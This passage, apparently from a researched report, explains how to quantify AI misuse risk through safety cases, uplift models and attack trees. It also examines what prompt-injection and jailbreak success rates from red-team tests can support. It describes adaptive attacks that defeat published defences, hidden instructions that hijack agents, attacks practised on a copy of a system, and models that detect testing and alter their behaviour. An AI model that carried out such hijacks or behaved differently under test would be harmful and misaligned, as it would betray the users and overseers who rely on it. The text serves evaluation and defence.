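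The uplift is R with the protected assistant minus R without any assistant. Some attackers would succeed anyway with textbooks and search engines, and the subtraction excludes their victims from the harm attributed to the developer.

### An invented example

All figures in this example are invented. Attackers make 100 attempts a year, each success causes £50 million of damage, and T is £20 million a year. An attacker with an unprotected assistant would make ten requests a week. The red team needs a week to get ten requests past the filters and loses another week to bans. Adding these two weeks to the original one means that an attacker needs three weeks to make one week's progress, so 12 weeks of effort achieves what four would with an unprotected assistant.

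| Attacker gives up after | Share of attempts | Chance of success, no assistant | Chance, unprotected assistant | Chance, protected assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 60% | 0 | 0.5% | 0 |
| 12 weeks | 30% | 0.1% | 3% | 0.5% |
| 36 weeks | 10% | 1% | 10% | 3% |
| **Expected yearly damage** | | **£6.5m** | **£110m** | **£22.5m** |

For the protected assistant, the average chance of success is (0.3 × 0.5 per cent) + (0.1 × 3 per cent), or 0.45 per cent. Multiplying this by 100 attempts and £50 million gives expected damage of £22.5 million. Subtracting the £6.5 million of damage that would have happened anyway leaves an uplift of £16 million, which is below T.

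The safeguards work best against less committed attackers. Those who give up after four weeks drop out of the calculation, and the most persistent tenth cause two-thirds of the remaining damage. A developer who has money for one more safeguard should probably choose one that a patient attacker can't wait out.

### The month after release

Clymer and colleagues have the red team keep working once the assistant is public, because many more people will then look for jailbreaks. The team also has a budget to buy jailbreaks on the black market. The developer must keep the risk forecast for one month ahead below T. If a forecast exceeds T, the developer has that month to repair the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access.

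Clymer and colleagues call the choice of one month arbitrary, but they offer a way to check it. They simulate a deployment in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. Risk then rises gradually, because novices need weeks or months to complete an attempt. In their illustration it takes three months to reach T, so a developer that reacts within one month has time to spare. A month would be much too slow for harms that someone could complete in a few days. They leave such harms to future work, so their analysis excludes a good deal, including many cyber attacks.

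Suppose the simulation in the invented example shows an uplift of £18 million a month after the safeguards fail completely. The developer can release the assistant, because even this forecast is below £20 million. Later, the red team buys a jailbreak that halves the time it takes to evade the safeguards, from two weeks to one week for every ten requests. If an unprotected assistant gives a 1 per cent chance of success after six weeks and 5 per cent after 18, the uplift would eventually settle at £33.5 million. The developer then has to patch the jailbreak or cut off access before attackers who have just started can finish.

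### The tree of claims

These calculations support only part of the safety case. Clymer and colleagues divide the top claim into smaller ones, and subdivide some of those, until evidence can support each one directly.

The developer first divides its argument into three claims: that the assistant can raise this class of risk only by helping novices along the route the developer has studied, that risk through that route stays below T while the safeguards and the one-month rule are in force, and that both will remain in force. The second claim needs most of the support. The developer must show that its evaluation does not understate the risk, which requires evidence, for example, that the harmful requests resemble those real attackers would make, that the red team is more skilled than a typical novice, and that the model behaves in the test as it will in use.

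A reviewer can check the evidence for each of these claims. Some have solid evidence, such as the contractors' terms of payment. But the evidence that the requests are representative and that the uplift model's inputs are cautious enough is "expert assessment". The reviewer can easily see from the tree how much of the argument depends on the experts.

### Scoring the steps of an attack

Nagaraja and Bahsi, whose hospital assistant appeared earlier, use published records of software flaws where Clymer and colleagues use a red team. They draw a tree of the ways an attacker could reach a goal, such as corrupting medical advice, and score each step with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale for the severity of flaws. The part of CVSS that measures how easy a flaw is to exploit is

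E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI

The four factors reflect whether the attacker can work remotely, how complex the attack is, what access rights it needs, and whether a legitimate user must act first. Each factor takes one of a few fixed values. To score a step, Nagaraja and Bahsi find a published flaw that resembles it and copy its values.

They then combine the scores for each step, using the easiest method where an attacker has a choice and the hardest step where the attacker must complete several in sequence. On the prompt injection path, the attacker first has to control what reaches the model. The easiest of five ways to do this, putting malware on a user's machine, scores 3.89. The injection itself also scores 3.89, so the whole path scores 3.89. Adding 3.6 for the harm of altered medical advice gives 7.5 out of 10 after rounding, which counts as high.

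The same arithmetic shows how much each control would help. Making just one of the five methods harder barely helps, because the attacker picks another. Filters that make injection more complex lower the path's score to 2.22, while hardening all five methods lowers it to 1.62. Adding a human approval step to the hardened system leaves the score at 1.62, since the two halves of the path are now equally hard. The method's main attraction is that a hospital could learn this before building anything.

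However, this scoring method has a serious gap as a way of using test results, because the calculation doesn't require any test of the hospital's own assistant. A filter that stops half of all injections and one that stops 99 per cent would both move the complexity value from "low" to "high", so the path would get the same score with either. Because the hardest step sets the score, a path with five hard steps also looks no safer than a path with one. Many of the paths in the study scored about 7.5, and Nagaraja and Bahsi advise readers to use the scores for ranking and comparison, which seems right. The scores can help a team decide what to fix first, but they can't show that the remaining risk is low enough to accept.

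### SaferAI's models of cyber attacks

SaferAI, a research organisation that promotes quantitative risk management, proposes that developers start from the level of risk that society will tolerate. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of no more than a 10 per cent chance per year that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. Campos and colleagues think that regulators should in principle set this tolerance, as the US aviation authority does when it limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours. The developer would then set pairs of thresholds, one for a sign of danger, such as the model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and one for a measure of protection, such as how often containment works. The developer would use a risk model to work out how good the protection must be,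 given the tolerance and the danger threshold.

The risk model that connects the thresholds is the difficult part. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a general procedure, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies it to nine kinds of cyber attack, from amateur phishing to state espionage. For each, Murray, Quarks and colleagues multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a success. An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so they calculate its chance of success by multiplying the chances of the steps. Three steps with a 50 per cent chance each give a 12.5 per cent chance overall, whereas Nagaraja and Bahsi's rule would rate the sequence by its hardest step alone.

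Murray and colleagues first estimate each quantity for a world in which attackers get no useful help from AI. They then ask experts how it would change if attackers had a model able to solve a particular benchmark task. They use two benchmarks: Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles that they rank by how long the fastest human team took, and BountyBench, which uses real flaws for which companies had offered rewards. Each expert gives a best guess and a range, and a computer repeatedly draws values from these ranges to produce a spread of possible yearly losses.

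In seven of the nine scenarios, the best models of autumn 2025 raised the estimated risk. AI seemed to help attackers in several ways at once, and none of the four quantities explained most of the increase. The estimates were higher still for a hypothetical model that can solve everything in both benchmarks. Models have improved a great deal since autumn 2025, so these higher estimates are probably more relevant now.

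Murray and colleagues assume that attackers can use everything the model is able to do, so their results don't account for safeguards. Clymer and colleagues need an estimate of risk without safeguards as an input, and have to get it from experts. The two methods could therefore be combined. Murray and colleagues' method could translate a capability score into the risk from an unprotected model, and the red-team curve from Clymer and colleagues' method could show how much of that risk remains with safeguards in place.

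### How much weight the numbers can bear

Critics of such models complain of false precision. In the invented example, an uplift of £16 million looks well below the £20 million threshold, but it depends on the developer's guess that there would be 100 attempts a year. If there are 130, the uplift is £20.8 million and the assistant should not be on sale, even though the test results are the same. The example also leaves out statistical error in the red team's results.

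Clymer and colleagues concede that their model is a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters", but argue that an uncertain model is generally more useful than none. They add that developers should be careful where the conclusion depends heavily on the model's details. Murray and colleagues go further and recommend against using their exact numbers for decisions at present. They publish the numbers so that experts can find exactly where they disagree.

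These replies work better for comparing safeguards than for deciding on a release. In the invented example, the number of attempts and the damage per success multiply every total equally, so they cancel in any ratio of totals. The safeguards cut expected damage by about four-fifths whether there are 100 attempts or 1,000. A developer can therefore compare two sets of safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are, though it still needs to know how patient they are. But the release decision depends on comparing the uplift with T, which requires estimates of both the number of attempts and the damage per success.

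Some data support the second complaint, that the inputs rest on guesses. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts about a structured exercise on one ransomware scenario, and nine agreed to take part. The experts gave estimates, discussed them in a workshop and then revised them. They differed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. One expert estimated a quantity at a third of its value in the world without AI, apparently having overlooked that figure. Another gave the same answer regardless of how capable the model was assumed to be.

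The study also had a language model play five imaginary experts. Its probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average, but its estimates of quantities were as much as 70 per cent lower. After the full calculation, the human estimates of the increase in risk could be more than ten times as high as the model's. It isn't clear which estimates were closer to the truth.

The usual defence is to choose cautious values, so that any error makes the system look more dangerous than it is. This works only up to a point, because the safety margins compound. If a developer doubles six quantities that the model multiplies together, the result is 64 times too high, and the developer may withhold a harmless product. Clymer and colleagues worry about "crying wolf" for this reason. Someone reading only the final figure also can't tell how much of it is caution, which makes it tempting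 to explain away a figure above T.

### Stating confidence in the argument

A safety case can also fail because a claim in the tree is false. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), by Barrett, Fox and colleagues, examines how sure a developer can be of a safety case's top claim. They applied a method called Assurance 2.0 to an argument that a model was incapable of helping with serious cyber attacks. The method requires the writers of a safety case to look for *defeaters*, or reasons why a step in the argument might not hold. The researchers found it hard to justify a number for overall confidence, although trying to produce one improved the argument.

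The number would often be disappointingly low. For example, if a safety case needs ten independent claims to be true, and the developer is 95 per cent sure of each, the chance that all ten hold is only about 60 per cent. In practice, the claims are rarely independent, because one overconfident team may have written several of them or the same evidence may support more than one.

When a threshold is set on expected harm, the estimate itself should also include doubt about the argument. Suppose the developer in the invented example thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that it has badly misjudged its red team and that the safeguards are worthless, in which case the uplift would be £103.5 million. Weighting that figure at 5 per cent and the original £16 million at 95 per cent gives an expected uplift of £20.4 million. The assistant passed before but now fails, even though most engineers would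 consider this degree of doubt modest.

A developer could respond by looking for the defeaters that would matter most. Here, it might hire a second red team to find out whether the first was effective, which would probably help the decision more than a more precise estimate of damage.

### Looking for evidence that the system is safe

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and give too little weight to evidence that it isn't, a tendency called confirmation bias. Leveson wanted engineers to spend their effort finding ways the system could cause an accident.

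The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In September 2006 one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod's safety case had been completed only the year before. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review published in 2009, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". The contractor had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. Many of those involved treated the safety case as paperwork because they assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying.

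Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter, have the people who operate the equipment produce them, and call them "risk cases" so that nobody would begin by assuming the conclusion. Clymer and colleagues' method also has some protection against bias, since it involves paying people to try to break the safeguards and can produce a figure above T. This protection is weakest where the developer has to choose inputs that no test can check, such as the number of attempts a year, because people who badly want to launch may sincerely find the lower guess more plausible.

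### OpenAI's guidelines

In September 2026 OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, early guidelines in which it calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The guidelines apply to the decision to start or continue a training run in which a model learns by trial and error, which comes earlier than the decision Clymer and colleagues address. OpenAI wants structured safety documentation before any such run on its most advanced models. It says it is difficult to make safety cases as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of capability brings its own complexity.

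The guidelines do address confirmation bias directly. According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team must look for holes in the safety case and independently assess the risk in a dissent report. The training team must respond. Senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. If somebody discovers a problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must begin preparing to pause all affected runs.

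Clymer and colleagues' tree includes the claim that a model would behave in tests as it does in use. In 2025 they could support this partly by arguing that language models did not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to get through safety testing. One guideline now requires OpenAI's training teams to track whether a model recognises that it is being tested and adjusts its behaviour. Anyone reusing the 2025 argument would need new evidence for that claim, but could keep the separate test of account bans.

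卜's account mentions no equivalent of T. The reviewers appear to weigh the case and the dissent against their own sense of what is acceptable, as they would under OpenAI's release framework. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* reported that the company had introduced safety cases and a required review before a model moves from research to staff use, and again before release.

How well a dissent report works will depend on whether employees feel free to write a harsh one. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026, including Jasmine Wang, who had co-led its safety cases programme. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's oversight bodies, that the way OpenAI handled the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute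 over AI risks* that OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

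## Attack tests: what a success rate can and cannot support

The accounting firm's 5 per cent estimate for a leak and the uplift model's chances of success both depend partly on how often an attack gets through. The attack success rate measures this only indirectly, because one team of testers might get 0 per cent and another 90 per cent from the same assistant, depending on how hard they try and what they count as a success.

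### The US government's hijacking test

In January 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, showed how much an attack's success rate can change when testers write new attacks. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes tests on an agent running on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then among the best models at resisting prompt injection. The tests used AgentDojo, built by researchers at ETH Zurich, which simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and the messaging service Slack. In each scenario, the user gives the agent a legitimate task, and while working on it the agent reads content in which an attacker has hidden a different task. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the attacker's task.

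The strongest existing attack succeeded 11 per cent of the time. CAISI and red teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute then wrote new attacks for this model. They practised on a random sample of the user tasks in the office workspace and measured success on the tasks they had held back, so an attack that worked only on the practice tasks would not have raised the score. Their strongest new attack succeeded 81 per cent of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three environments, which they had not been designed for.

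The 11 per cent figure came from a static test, which uses a fixed set of attacks written without the tested system in mind. The measurement was correct and showed that the model resisted known attacks much better than its predecessor, but it was a poor guide to what would happen once somebody studied the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is now two years old, so neither figure describes a current product.

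CAISI also broke down a mean success rate of 57 per cent across five of the attacker's tasks. These ranged from emailing a stranger a harmless message to copying the user's largest files, deleting them and demanding a ransom. The attacks often got the agent to download and run a malicious program, but they succeeded much less often at stealing a large amount of data, which would do great damage.

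An average success rate across attacks could easily mislead the accounting firm. Suppose one attack gets the assistant to send a pointless email 90 per cent of the time, at a cost of £50, and another gets it to leak tax returns 5 per cent of the time, at a cost of £400,000. The average is 47.5 per cent. But the expected loss per attempt is £45 for the email and £20,000 for the leak, so the leak accounts for almost all the risk even though it usually fails.

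### Twelve published defences

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. For most of them, the original reports gave attack success rates near zero. Adaptive attacks got past most of the 12 more than 90 per cent of the time.

In their automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes attacks, tries them on the defended model, scores the results and uses the scores to propose better ones. In one version, a language model rewrites the more successful attacks. In another, the attacking model is trained on the scores as it goes. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they chose the method they thought most likely to work.

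These are some of their results for prompt injection:

| Defence | Idea | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Mark the trusted text, or repeat the user's request after the untrusted text | Above 95%, against as little as 1% for static attacks |
| MetaSecAlign | Train the model on examples of attacks | 96%, against 2% for static attacks |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Have a separate model flag suspicious text | Above 90% |
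| PIGuard | Same | 71% |
| MELON | Run the agent again with a dummy task and see whether it takes the same actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

Defences against jailbreaks did no better. Circuit Breakers, which trains a model to resist harmful requests, failed every time.

Nasr and colleagues used each defence's own tests where they could, so the success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. PIGuard, for example, may have had an easier test than MetaSecAlign. The results do show that defences built around known attacks give little protection against new ones. Researchers had found the same in image recognition, where the training that helped was the kind that generated new attacks as it went along. Filters have the added problem that a successful injection can look like an ordinary note about office procedure, and a filter strict enough to catch it would also block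 a lot of genuine mail.

### Is the test attacker too strong?

Some of the automated attacks received a filter's confidence score after every try, and Nasr and colleagues put no tight limit on computing power. A reasonable objection is that few criminals have these advantages. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 raises a similar point about the company's own adaptive tests. Real attackers usually don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and every extra attempt makes them more likely to be noticed.

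Nasr and colleagues answer that security researchers normally assume an attacker who knows the design, and that a defence isn't really secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors. They also have some evidence that the advantages weren't decisive, because competitors with limited information and feedback still broke every defence they faced. On a selected set of scenarios, the competitors collectively succeeded in all, while the automated search succeeded in 69 per cent. That comparison is between hundreds of people and one program, but criminals also work in large numbers.

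This answer is convincing against relying on one of these defences alone. It is less useful for deciding whether to accept a risk, because Nasr and colleagues deliberately did not study how hard each defence was to break. A filter that a specialist can beat in a week may stop every fraudster who copies an attack from a forum, and they think filters are useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks. Their results rule out the argument that attacks on these systems nearly always fail. A firm could still argue that stealing its tax returns takes more effort than they are worth to a thief, but it would need evidence about attackers' time, such as the red-team curve in Clymer and colleagues' safety case.

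The attacker's position also matters. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish an adversary who can send a system many queries and learn from its answers from one who only controls content that the system may later read. A stranger emailing the accountants is in the second, weaker position, because they never see the assistant's summary and learn that an attack worked only when the documents arrive. But the stranger could buy the same assistant, practise on a private mailbox, and email the accountants only after finding an attack that works.

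Attackers could even practice on another company's model. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports on a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models. They succeeded against all 13, although some models were hijacked far more often than others. Attacks that worked on the more robust models tended to work on the weaker ones too, but not the other way round. A firm with a cheap, weak model may therefore face attacks developed against a much more robust one.

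### No successes in 300 attempts

Suppose the firm's red team makes 300 attempts to hijack the email assistant and none succeeds. The measured rate is zero, but the true rate could be higher. If each attempt had a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. The testers can therefore say, with 95 per cent confidence, that the rate is below about 1 per cent.

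For any number of attempts n without a success, the upper bound p is the solution to

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

which is close to 3/n when n is large. Statisticians call this the *rule of three*. The bound is not an estimate of the rate, and it doesn't mean there is a 95 per cent chance that the rate is lower. It means that if the rate were higher than p, a test of this size would rarely come out clean.

If the firm receives 20,000 hostile emails a year, a bound of 1 per cent still allows for up to about 200 successful attacks. To lower the bound to one a year, the red team would need about 60,000 clean attempts to show that the success rate is below one in 20,000. Even then, a firm that expects one leak a year has nearly a two in three chance of at least one. Showing that the chance of any leak is below 5 per cent a year would take about 1.2 million clean attempts.

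Automated testers can make 60,000 attempts, but the calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent. Suppose the 300 attempts were 30 different emails, each sent ten times because a model doesn't always respond in the same way. The test then covers only 30 attacks, so the upper bound on the share of such emails that could work is nearer 10 per cent.

More seriously, nobody can take a random sample of next year's hostile emails. The rule of three works for light bulbs because the bulbs in the test come from the same factory as those in the shop. Most fraudsters may write much cruder emails than the red team did, so the bound of 200 may be far too high. But if one of them discovers an attack the red team never thought of, the bound no longer applies. Someone who finds a working attack will also reuse it. As Anthropic points out, the same email could go to a thousand inboxes and compromise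 every agent that summarises it. The accountants might therefore go three years without a leak and then have dozens in one morning.

The same caution applies to published results in which no attack succeeded. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios. Even for scenarios of exactly this kind, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 2.3 per cent on the success rate. In September 2026 Anthropic published results from 110 browser scenarios, with ten attempts at each. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in seven scenarios without safeguards and in none with the company's strongest safeguards on. The test used attacks that professional red teamers had developed against an older model, Opus 4.7, so the zero doesn't show how the protected system would hold up against someone who had studied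 it.

### When the attacker tries again

A fraudster whose first email fails can send another, so an attack's success rate depends on the number of attempts. The security company Gray Swan tests repeated attempts using attacks from a public arena where thousands of expert red teamers try to break leading models. Anthropic published the results for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. Willison (2025), in *Claude Opus 4.5, and why evaluating new LLMs is increasingly difficult*, transcribes the success rates as 4.7 per cent after one attempt, 33.6 per cent after ten and 63.0 per cent after 100. The rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 were about 12.5 per cent after one attempt and rose to 92.0 and 87.8 per cent respectively after 100. Gray Swan had picked attacks that worked on several models, and The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* describes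 them as "very strong", so an ordinary fraudster would probably succeed less often.

If every attempt had the same independent 4.7 per cent chance, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be 1 − (1 − 0.047)ᵏ. This works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100:

| Attempts | Observed | Same chance every time | Two kinds of scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
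| 10 | 33.6% | 38% | 34% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% | 63% |

The observed rate is so far below 99 per cent because the weakness is concentrated in some scenarios. The last column assumes that an attempt has a 7.5 per cent chance of success in 63 per cent of scenarios and no chance in the rest. This assumption reproduces all three results almost exactly. Other mixtures would fit too, and with enough attempts, attacks would probably also succeed in the resistant scenarios.

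The average therefore describes hardly any actual system. An attacker with ten attempts has a 54 per cent chance of success if the accountants' assistant resembles the weaker scenarios and almost none if it resembles the resistant ones, compared with the published 34 per cent. The firm can't tell which it resembles without results for scenarios like its own. CAISI saw a similar pattern when it tried each of its five tasks 25 times. The average success rate rose from 57 to 80 per cent, but if every attempt had had an independent 57 per cent chance, at least one attempt at each task would almost certainly have succeeded.

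Willison concludes that people should design applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model. That seems right for an assistant that reads email, because an attacker can keep sending messages with little effort. It is less obviously right for a system that locks an account after the second suspicious request.

### The figures from late 2026

Models have improved much since then. On a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, Anthropic reports attack success rates against Claude Fable 5.1 of 0.1, 0.7 and 1.0 per cent after one, ten and 15 attempts. Among other developers' models, the lowest rate after 15 attempts was 9.2 per cent, and most were between 24 and 53 per cent.

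Those attacks came from competitions that had targeted other models. Anthropic's comparison leaves out the models that participants had attacked directly, because those models tend to do worse. This makes the comparison fairer, but it also means nobody had adapted the attacks to Fable 5.1.

For an adaptive test, Anthropic uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. In September Anthropic published results for both the existing version and a stronger one that had trained for longer on more varied attacks. The table shows results with the models' extended reasoning, or "thinking", switched on and without special filters for injections:

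| Model | Existing Shade: attempts | Scenarios broken | Stronger Shade: attempts | Scenarios broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 90.93% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.47% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looked safer than Fable 5.1 in earlier tests, but much less safe once the attacker improved. A customer who relied on the earlier results would have misjudged which model better resists the stronger attack. Attack success rates are more reliable for comparing models than for predicting losses, but even a comparison holds only for the attacker used in the test.

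Anthropic calls the stronger test "highly permissive" because Shade trains on the same 40 scenarios it then attacks. CAISI had avoided this overlap by holding tasks back for testing. The 56.87 per cent success rate is closer to what the accountants would face from an attacker who had practised on a copy of their assistant and mailbox than from a stranger.

It matters just as much whether a success rate counts attempts or scenarios. When Anthropic added filters that inspect what the model reads, the stronger Shade's success rate against Opus 5 fell from 90.93 to 18.21 per cent of attempts, but Shade still broke all 40 scenarios at least once. The filters would help a lot against a fraudster who sends one email and moves on, but they made no difference in this test against someone who can try 200 times unnoticed.

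Small numbers of scenarios can also produce odd results. In Anthropic's 2025 tests of computer use, where the agent operates a screen directly, the attack success rate against Sonnet 4.5 after 200 attempts was 85.7 per cent without safeguards and 92.9 per cent with them. Those percentages match 12 and 13 scenarios out of 14, so the safeguards' apparent harm may come from a single scenario.

### Which model did the testers attack?

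Fable 5.1's results are also hard to interpret because some of the answers come from an older model, Opus 4.8. When Fable 5.1's safety classifiers detect a request that may involve hacking, they can pass it to Opus 4.8 to answer. Anthropic found that about 64 per cent of requests in the stronger Shade test went to Opus 4.8. All the successful attacks came from those requests, and none from the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

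The classifiers determined which requests reached Fable 5.1 and may have diverted the most dangerous ones, so the results don't establish that Fable 5.1 is almost immune or that the 56.87 per cent belongs to Opus 4.8. Customers also can't buy Fable 5.1 without this routing, so the combined figure is the relevant one for a deployer whose requests would trigger the classifiers about as often as those in the test. An accountant's email probably looks less like hacking than a coding task does. On Gray Swan's benchmark, roughly half of the coding runs fell back to Opus 4.8, compared with under 10 per cent of those involving office-style tools or computer use.

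The environment a model runs in can affect attack success more than the model itself. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all attacks in a coding environment in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, 17.8 per cent of single attempts succeeded, and after 200 attempts the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards. A reader could not have predicted these rates from the coding result alone.

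### Deciding whether an attack succeeded

For prompt injection, a program can often check whether the attack worked, for example by checking whether a file left the mailbox. A jailbreak is harder to grade because someone has to judge whether the answer is harmful. Testers with thousands of answers usually have another language model grade them. Nasr and colleagues found these automated graders unreliable, since an attack can fool the grader as well as the model. They checked their successful attacks by hand to make sure that the automated search had not just found ways to get high scores from the grader.

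Even a good grader can distort a low rate. If p is the true success rate, s the share of real successes that the grader recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, then the measured rate m is

m = s × p + f × (1 − p)

Suppose attacks on the email assistant succeed 1 per cent of the time, and the grader recognises 95 per cent of successes (s) but wrongly flags 2 per cent of failures (f). The measured rate (m) is about 2.9 per cent, and about two-thirds of the reported successes are false. If the testers know s and f, they can calculate the true rate as (m − f)/(s − f). They can estimate s and f by having people check a sample of the grader's decisions, including attempts it marked as failures.

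Missed successes are more dangerous when the test records no successful attacks. If the grader recognises only 80 per cent of successes, 300 attempts with none recorded give an upper bound of about 1.25 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the grader always misses a certain kind of leak, no number of attempts will reveal it.

In its 2025 browser tests, Anthropic used a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to grade the results. It reported that Haiku missed hardly any successful attacks but might count some failed attacks as successes, so the published rates were probably too high. According to Anthropic, new safeguards reduced the attack success rate for Opus 4.5 from 8.0 to 1.4 per cent. Even a few false successes would matter at a rate that low. The company also counted only attacks that the agent encountered. Otherwise, an agent too incompetent to reach the malicious page would have appeared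 secure. By September 2026, Anthropic was using a program to check the outcome in its browser tests.

People can disagree about whether a jailbreak succeeded even after reading the model's answers. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of supposedly dangerous output from Claude Fable 5 and concluded that some had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general, publicly available information. A tester who counts any answer on a forbidden subject as a success will report a higher rate than one who counts only answers that would help an attacker. The definition of success has to be settled before the test, because afterwards the researcher and the company each have reasons to prefer their own.

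### How quickly results go out of date

A measured attack success rate can change even when the model stays the same. The Decoder reports a rate of 2.0 per cent for Opus 5 after 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark. Anthropic's September system card reports 4.8 per cent for the same model and number of attempts. The later results included nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks, and Gray Swan had run the tests with the fallback to older models in place. Gray Swan plans to update the benchmark every quarter. It also gives developers data on attacks against their own models to help them train defences, but withholds some attacks to keep the benchmark useful.

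Results are even harder to compare when the model changes. With extended thinking on, Opus 4.5 resisted every attack in Anthropic's computer-use test in November 2025, even after 200 attempts. Three months later, Opus 4.6 had the 78.6 per cent attack success rate reported by VentureBeat. Anthropic had said after the earlier test that it would develop stronger attacks, so the change might reflect a weaker model, a better attacker or both. In each case, a company that upgraded could not rely on the older model's perfect score.

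Model versions don't last long. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on 9 November, ten weeks after the system card with the figures above. A deployer that spent two months on its own tests would have had about a week to use the results before the next version.

Settings can change without anyone noticing. Gray Swan discovered that some tests in Anthropic's earlier system cards were labelled "without thinking" although the models had been thinking. Anthropic had changed the default its service uses when a customer leaves that setting blank. The mistake matters because thinking can greatly affect the success rate. In the 2025 computer-use test, Anthropic found that attacks succeeded in no scenarios when Opus 4.5 used extended thinking but in 28.6 per cent of them when it didn't. The accounting firm could have the same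 problem if its assistant relies on a default that the supplier later changes.

### What to ask for beside a success rate

Anyone deciding whether to accept a risk should ask who carried out the attacks, how long they had, and what they knew about the defences. The report should give the number of different attacks, the total number of attempts, and the success rate in each scenario. It should also list the exact model version and settings, the tools and filters in use, and the date.

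A useful report for the accounting firm might read like this. Between 2 and 13 November 2026, two testers who knew how the mail filter worked spent ten working days attacking the assistant. It ran on a named version of the model, with thinking on and access to the mail archive and the send function. The testers wrote 30 hostile emails and sent each ten times. A program that checked outgoing mail found no leaks. The firm will repeat the test if the supplier changes the model or its default settings, if anyone gives the assistant a new tool, or if a new kind of attack becomes public.

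A report that two people spent ten days devising 30 attacks, none of which succeeded, is more useful to the partner who has to sign than "0 per cent". Up to about one in ten similar attacks could still work, and the test doesn't cover attacks that would take longer to devise. If the firm's tax records would be worth two months' work to a criminal, the partner could pay for a longer test or stop the assistant from sending documents outside the firm.

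## Capability tests: when a model is judged too dangerous for ordinary release

The accounting firm's red team tested how well the email assistant withstood attacks. Developers of frontier models also have to consider how much harm an attacker could do with the model, which they measure with capability tests. Testers usually switch off the model's safeguards first, because some users will get round them. The results show how much harm the safeguards have to prevent. If the potential harm is great enough, the developer can't offer the model to everyone on ordinary terms, however well it resists prompt injection.

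Much of the best evidence concerns cyber offence, because testers can check automatically whether a break-in worked. Nobody can safely run the same kind of test to see whether a model could help someone release a pathogen.

### From exam questions to company networks

The easiest tests to run are question sets. A model might have to identify which of four pieces of code contains a flaw, and a program can mark thousands of answers in minutes. The score reflects what the model knows about hacking, but not whether it can work through the many failed attempts that a real attack involves.

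Capture-the-flag puzzles test some of that persistence. The model receives a small vulnerable program or server and has to extract a secret string from it. According to Digital Today, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in April 2026 that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved an average of 71.4 per cent of the institute's hardest puzzles, compared with 68.6 per cent for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 took under 11 minutes to finish one task that could take a human expert about 12 hours.

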